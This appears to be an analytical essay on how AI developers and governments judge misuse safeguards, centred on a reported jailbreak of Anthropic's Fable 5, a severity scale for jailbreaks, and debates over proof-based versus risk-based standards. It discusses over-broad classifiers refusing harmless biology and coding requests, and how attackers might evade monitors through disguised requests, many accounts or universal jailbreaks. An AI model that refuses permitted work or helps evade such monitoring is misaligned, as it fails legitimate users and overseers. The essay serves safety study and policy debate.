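Officials gave a much more serious account, reported by Fox Business, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, disputed this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that Fable could demonstrate how a flaw might be exploited, but that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

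Anthropic tested whether other models could match what Fable 5 had done. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with other models.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique itself. Weaker models can often find known or planted flaws, so a test limited to such flaws can't show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

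Outsiders can check very little of this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons, and Amazon said it does not share the details of such discussions. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose to brief. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

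The case is therefore better evidence about how a government and a developer react to a jailbreak than about how strong the safeguards were. A single case can't show how many other bypasses exist or how officials would treat another company.

### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, rather than dismissing the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

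Officials had some reason for caution even if the first demonstration was minor. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different safeguards, and Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. On the first day, nobody could be sure what else the technique might unlock. If it did give users access to Mythos's abilities, leaving the model on sale for another week could have done far more harm than suspending it for a week. Some critics also thought Anthropic had helped bring about the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had written "the legal predicate" itself by describing its product as a munition, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

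But the full extent of a jailbreak is usually unclear when someone first reports it, so the same reasoning could justify suspending a powerful model after almost any report. Anthropic made a similar objection, saying that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That probably overstated the immediate effect, since an official told Axios that the government was concerned only about models at least as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's claim becomes more accurate as other companies' models reach that level. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

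Anthropic's objection assumes that officials would not accept any jailbreak, but the public record doesn't establish this. Sacks described a demand to fix one problem. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) comes closest to reporting a stricter demand. It lists models that "can't be jailbroken" as "one option" for resolving the dispute, but it doesn't attribute the idea to any official and adds that perfect resistance may be impossible. The department then lifted the controls even though Anthropic still said openly that people would find more jailbreaks. That decision fits a robustness standard, but officials never said what rate of misuse or kind of attacker they had in mind.

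Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than good. Stamos organised an open letter against it that had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, while attackers could get the same help from other models. They also asked the government to give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems before it acts, according to Defense One (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, so the signatures are good evidence that defenders valued the model, but not of what Amazon had found.

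Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to issue the order at all. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, says the letter cited two powers. One covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found two novelties in how the department used them:

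- It treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only a model's weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. Three of its own published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to grant this power, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

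Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knew of no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might lead AI companies to keep more models to themselves and tell the government less about possible weaknesses (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Others suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. A White House official said the order was unrelated to that dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that Congress should create a transparent process with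 consistent rules (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't cover variations on that technique.

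Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that few of the organisations that most need help will ever qualify for Mythos, so the rest will have to use a model that keeps handing their work to a weaker one.

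If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about Amazon's findings, the change made defenders' work harder in order to block help that attackers could already get from several other models. The change would have been more worthwhile if the technique could have led to greater harm.

### How the safety margin works

The dispute over whether Amazon had found a real jailbreak arose partly because Fable 5 blocks many requests that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

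| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block all |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
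| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow all |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk requests that the classifiers block anyway, along with some benign ones. It protects against requests that look safer than they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, that harmful requests score 70 or more, and that an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmful request that should score 75 now scores 55, so it gets through if the classifier blocks everything above 60 but fails if it blocks everything above 40. The wording would get a request that should score 55 past the lower threshold, but that request is probably harmless. A wording that lowered scores by 40 points would get the harmful request past both thresholds.

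A wide margin therefore makes serious jailbreaks harder but trivial ones more common. When the classifiers block a harmless request, getting the model to answer it anyway counts as a "jailbreak", so the number of reported bypasses can rise even as the model becomes safer. Anthropic says every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind.

Amazon's result is harder to classify. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk under Anthropic's categories, but developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. The one demonstration of an exploit was arguably high-risk. Anthropic regards it as routine defensive work, and its best evidence is that even Haiku 4.5 could do the same. Anthropic published these categories only after the controls had ended, so officials could not have used them to judge Amazon's report in June.

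The margin was especially wide in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, moving it from second place to 94th. If the first figure is its accuracy on the questions it answered, it refused about 40% of the questions.

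On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, though still not about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

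Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. It gave no figures for how many harmful requests each version missed, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

The company could instead have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, which it estimated would have delayed general release by weeks or months. The broad filter let programmers and writers use the model in the meantime, and the problems it caused mostly affected biologists.

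### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step were fivefold, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

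| Axis | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
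| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Capability gain means uplift, so even a broad, easy and public technique is CJS-0 if attackers could already do everything it allows.

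The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced a single result that is dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may be much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that remain open. The rule prevents a company from lowering a bad score afterward, although the company can still influence the result by giving low scores on the axes.

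Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw found in a widely used piece of logging software in December 2021. In two of the example's three versions, the jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, before any other tool can. The jailbreak therefore provides a real capability gain, and the assessor goes on to score the other three axes.

In the third version, the model finds the flaw today, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, and only the other available tools differ.

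If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. But the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, because officials believed the jailbreak unlocked abilities that no other public model had, which would have meant a high capability gain. Both sides could have used the scale to see that they needed to test whether other public models had the same abilities, but they would still have needed time and access to do so.

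Measuring severity against other available tools also creates a problem for the industry. Suppose two companies sell models that can find the same dangerous flaws, and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company could truthfully say that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other model. Both jailbreaks would score zero, and the scale would give neither company a reason to fix its model first. A developer with poor safeguards could lower the scores of its more careful competitors in the same way. The scale is a reasonable guide to how urgently one company should act, but someone also needs to track the combined risk from all models.

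Anthropic promises a specific response only to the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, it will start adding preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the jailbreak's severity. It also said it would give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

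### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will delay some launches.

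In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, to give Anthropic time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The release pause is more relevant to outside attackers than the training delay, because it depends directly on whether the classifiers are good enough.

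Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, releasing it behind very broad filters instead of waiting for better ones. It did not say why it wouldn't do so again. A more capable model might make each missed request more dangerous, so that even a wide safety margin would no longer be enough. Or customers might not accept a margin wide enough to make up for weak classifiers.

The decision is some evidence that a developer will hold back a product over safeguards without a government order. Johnson's report gives no measure of the company's standard and no date for the end of the pause, so it is hard to tell how demanding the company was. Amodei called such delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been responding to other parts of the essay.

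## Arguments over which standard to demand

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because nobody had said how good its safeguards needed to be. Some researchers think catastrophic misuse has to be impossible. Others favor the robustness standard, under which developers keep the rate of such misuse below a stated limit or its cost to attackers above a stated amount.

### Why one success might be too many

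Engineers usually learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines fix the rest of the fleet. But a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after a developer has fixed the model that helped make it, so the developer can't start with a modest failure rate and improve it after the first disaster.

Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. An expert may need 30 hours to find one, but anyone the expert shares it with may be able to use it in minutes.

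A model with enough users will have many attackers even if only a tiny fraction of users intend harm. If one user in ten million wants to cause mass harm, a model with 500 million users has 50 users who do.

Safeguards also tend to stop the least capable attackers. Suppose that 990 novices each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack and ten trained scientists each have a 10% chance. On average, each group would succeed about once. A safeguard that stopped every novice but none of the scientists would stop 99% of the attackers but prevent only about half of the successful attacks.

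These arguments give even people who dislike strict rules a reason to support them. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* favors targeted measures where possible, because restricting what a model can do also blocks good uses. But it acknowledges that the benefits of fairly blunt restrictions may outweigh their drawbacks when the possible harm is severe.

### Proofs instead of filters

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, set out an ambitious plan for making misuse impossible. They accept only a mathematical proof as a guarantee, because they expect advanced AI to find and exploit almost any weakness in a system, and even the cleverest attacker can't do what is provably impossible.

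Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it obeys a written specification. One specification might be that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Special hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program that lacked one. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans. Data-centre chips would run only certified AI, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would need proofs of safety before they operated. They say such a system could "eliminate misuse", even of open-weight models, because a downloaded model still needs a chip to run on. That would require global standards for powerful chips, and attackers could still use older chips that lack the checks.

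The plan would not secure today's chatbots. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They would use the models to discover useful methods, then turn those methods into ordinary software whose properties people can prove.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only against flaws in the program itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

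Biological systems are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the DNA proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a proof based on a model of the world only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality.

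A comment published with Dickson's essay calls this criticism partly a straw man, because supporters of provable safety also propose DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could instead limit a machine to sequences approved by a biosafety board. They would then need to prove only that it rejects all others, which is much easier than proving what a sequence does in a human body. But the board could still approve a dangerous sequence, and researchers would have to wait for its decisions.

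*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) states the general limit formally. It defines a program *P* as safe if no input *x* ever leads to a violation, at any step *s*:

Safe(*P*) := ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

A proof that a program meets this definition guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the proof checker is reliable and that the mathematical definition of a violation matches what people mean by harm. If the definition leaves out a dangerous outcome, the system can still be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

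Finding proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could verify existing programs with 96% success, up from 68% a year earlier. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded between 27% and 82% of the time, depending on the programming language. Dickson's doubt that advances in AI would help much before it was too late now looks weaker, though better theorem-proving still leaves open how to define "harmful to humans".

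Tegmark's own policy proposal is milder than the impossibility standard. In an earlier talk with the same title, Tegmark (2023) said of an attacker using superintelligence, "You really want it to be impossible for the adversary to win." But in that talk he also proposed banning artificial general intelligence unless it had at least "quantitative safety bounds", and compared this with the rules for medicines. Regulators approve medicines with known rates of side effects, so his proposal would be a strict robustness standard.

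### Why others would accept a low rate of misuse

No known filter stops all harmful help from a general-purpose model while allowing all harmless help, and for some rules no such filter can exist. A developer required to make misuse impossible would therefore have to block whole subjects or withdraw the model.

Blocking more can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter might withhold a warning, a remedy or an unfamiliar way of finding a security flaw. They present these harms as possible, not as observed in a particular filter, but argue that developers can't assume refusals are harmless. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch to reduce false positives (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

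The costs of a stricter safeguard can exceed its benefits, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a stricter filter cuts its annual probability from 0.10% to 0.05%. That saves an average of $500 million a year, so the filter is worthwhile even if it causes 10 million needless refusals a year that cost $20 each. A second, still stricter filter that cuts the probability to 0.04% saves another $100 million a year, but if it causes 50 million more needless refusals, they cost $1 billion. The impossibility standard would still require the developer to use the second filter.

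Supporters of that standard can reply that all these figures are guesses, and that a large enough loss would justify almost any number of refusals. This argument is much stronger for a pandemic that could kill a large share of humanity than for an attack that shuts down a bank.

Attackers may also be able to get similar help elsewhere, in which case blocking it in one model hurts legitimate users and protects few people. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's severity scale, since every company could use it to excuse weak safeguards.

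Finally, a jailbreak is only one step in an attack. The attacker may still need materials, laboratory skill or a way past a company's security staff. An attacker with a 20% chance of getting the AI's help and a 0.5% chance of completing everything else has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Halving either figure halves that chance, so a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be valuable.

Under the approach in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". If the model lacks dangerous abilities, showing that is enough. If it has them, the developer must show that the safeguards control the risk.

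### Managing misuse without a robust model

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people could still jailbreak its models. Their plan relies on an attacker needing hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, while the company has to catch only one of the requests.

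The company would leave risky biology out of its main model. It would offer a separate biology model to users who had proved their identity, perhaps at five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would look for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. Some might see only part of a conversation or a paraphrase of it, which would make it harder for an attacker to fool them all. Human experts would then read the most suspicious exchanges. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would ban the user permanently and tell the FBI.

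Suppose the experts can read one request in 1,000, and the monitors have a 5% chance of sending them any given harmful request from a skilled attacker. If an attack takes 100 requests, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough against hundreds of attackers. With 200, the chance that at least one would finish is about 70%. They therefore suggest that the company should shut down the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations. If attackers came one after another, the chance that one had finished by the time the company caught its fourth would be only about 2%. The rule would help much less if many attackers started at once or if investigators were slow.

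The 99.4% figure is also correct only if the monitors have an independent chance of catching each request. In practice, a disguise that gets past them once may get past them every time. If the monitors always detected 5% of disguises and never detected the rest, 95% of attackers would finish, even though the average detection rate was still 5%.

The number of requests also matters, since an attacker who needed only ten would have about a 40% chance of being caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that so few answers would help much with bioterrorism, but they admit that this might be a key point of disagreement. Their doubt is more reasonable about a novice than about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise.

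Another objection is that the monitors are also filters, so they too have to withstand attack. If the biology model received a million requests a day and experts read the most suspicious 0.1%, they would have to read 1,000 requests, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. If attackers could disguise their requests well enough to escape the top 0.1% but not the top 10%, the experts would have to read 100,000 a day, which would take more than 600 people working full time. Monitoring therefore reduces how robust a filter has to be but doesn't remove the need for robustness.

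Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose a fair test of the whole plan. A team of experts in biology and language models would try to make about 50 varied requests related to bioterrorism without being caught. The team could practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models. The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers didn't test whether attackers could avoid being caught, because they didn't ban participants.

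They thought monitoring didn't need to be as reliable for cybercrime, because thousands of people already hacked for a living and AI would mainly make their work cheaper. They estimated that a company might keep the damage below $100 million if it let through no more than about 100,000 harmful requests. That estimate is out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a hardened test network by itself, so a single request could start a whole attack.

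The plan also covers only models that a company runs itself. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, another copy of the essay, argued that if open-weight models were the more likely route to misuse, someone would have to stop their release or make them much more expensive to retrain. The reply was that the plan was meant only for companies serving AI to customers. FBI referrals would also do little about the foreign, state-linked scientists in Anthropic's biology cases.

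### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer that accepts some risk has to show how much remains. The example safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote with the AI Security Institute gives a detailed method for doing so.

The developer chooses one route to harm and one kind of attacker, here a novice, and red-teamers measure how many hours it takes to get that attacker's requests past the safeguards. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model would give. It then adds time for bans, combines the red-teamers' results and extends them to longer attacks.

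The next step is to convert hours into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends *t* hours succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to try. The annual risk is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

Safeguards work by slowing attackers down. If a novice makes *Q* requests an hour with an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. The red-team results give *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. The novice then has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later:

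*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. Suppose that 20 people try each year, anyone who spends long enough has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $10 billion in damage. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

| Situation | Hours needed | Attackers willing to spend them | Average damage a year |
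|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1,000 | 1% | $20 million |
| Unprotected model | 100 | 80% | $1.6 billion |
| Protected model | 400 | 5% | $100 million |

The protected model adds $80 million a year to the existing risk, while the unprotected one would add $1.58 billion. If the limit were $100 million, the developer could release the protected model. But if 10% of attackers were willing to spend 400 hours, rather than 5%, the added risk would be $180 million, which exceeds the limit. Red-teaming can measure the 400 hours, but experts have to estimate the 5% without any survey of attackers.

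Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, since the public may find jailbreaks that its own team missed. It retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

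Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month was short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed a long time to complete an attack. They warn that the method would not work for attacks that take only a few days or a few requests, so it suits biological attacks by novices much better than cyber attacks by AI agents.

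The finished safety case lists each claim with its evidence, which for many claims is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious figures. One of the false assumptions is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model. A capable adversary would instead ask an open-weight model most of the questions and use the protected one only for the rest.

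The method is still useful because it makes disagreements specific. A critic can challenge the number of attempts or the hours needed, instead of arguing about whether a model is "safe". The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach and expects developers to keep revising their safety cases as threats and abilities change.

### How small chances add up

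Both sides can find support in simple calculations, because modest changes in the assumptions produce enormous changes in the result. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to jailbreak a model. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unseen and a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught. Nothing happens the rest of the time, so the attacker tries again. The chance of one success before capture is:

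0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

If the attacker needs ten answers and a separate jailbreak for each, the chance of getting all ten before being caught is (1/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7 in 100 million. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Chance of getting all ten answers |
|---|---|
| Ten separate jailbreaks and one account | 1.7 in 100 million |
| Chance of capture falls from 5% to 2.5% per attempt | 3.6 in a million |
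| Attacker has 20 accounts and keeps the answers after each ban | 1.5% |
| One universal jailbreak, with a 5% chance of capture at each later use | 10.5% |
| One universal jailbreak, with no later chance of capture | 16.7% |

Halving the detection rate makes the attacker about 220 times as likely to succeed. Having 20 accounts makes success almost a million times as likely, and an undetected universal jailbreak makes it ten million times as likely. On these figures, preventing universal jailbreaks and making bans hard to evade matter more than moderately improving detection.

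The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

If there are 1,000 serious attackers, keeping the chance of at least one success below 1% requires each attacker's chance to be no more than about one in 100,000. This is the best numerical argument for a very strict standard, but nobody knows how many serious attackers there are. If there were only ten, each could have a one-in-1,000 chance and the chance of at least one success would still be about 1%.

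The chance that at least one attacker succeeds depends on whether attackers succeed or fail independently. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If they all rely on the same technique, which has a 0.1% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for nobody, the chance of any success is only 0.1%, but success would mean 1,000 attacks. The average number of successes is one in both cases. A government that fears even a single pandemic would prefer that attackers share a technique, while one that could cope with isolated attacks but not with hundreds at once would prefer that they succeed or fail independently.

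### Exact rules where they are possible

Amer and colleagues recommend exact enforcement where a monitor can reliably stop listed actions. Where a safeguard has to judge the meaning or effect of text, they would replace "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

The same approach could apply to access and to the model's weights. A developer can require that only approved accounts reach an unrestricted model and that no copy of the weights leave its computers. Engineers may be able to prove that particular software enforces these rules, but such a proof wouldn't protect against a dishonest customer or a bribed employee. Exact rules can block specific routes to misuse but can't guarantee that no misuse occurs. They are still worth demanding, especially against cyber attacks, where more of the harmful actions take place on computers that defenders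 control.

For everything else, a useful standard has to describe the attacker in detail. It might require, for example, that five specialists with $1 million, six months and access to open-weight models have less than a 1% chance of getting a listed kind of help before the developer stops them. It could also require that the safeguards refuse fewer than 2% of legitimate requests from virologists, since a developer could otherwise meet the first requirement by refusing everything.

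Current claims are much less complete. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier, but that figure covers only one known technique.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes a legal standard for the whole industry. A government agency could act if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. This is a robustness standard, but it doesn't define how large a risk is "significant" or which attackers count. To guard against government overreach, the proposal would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so a lenient evaluator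 could let a dangerous model through.

Amer and colleagues also want someone to have the information, time and authority to challenge a safeguard and to change or suspend it. That would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, and would let researchers contest needless refusals.

The hardest problem for the mixed position is measurement. To show with 95% confidence that specialist teams have less than a 1% chance of success, a developer would need about 300 independent teams to try and all fail. To show that the chance is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 teams. No developer could recruit that many, so it would have to test each layer of safeguards separately and multiply the success rates. That calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker would try to make them fail together.
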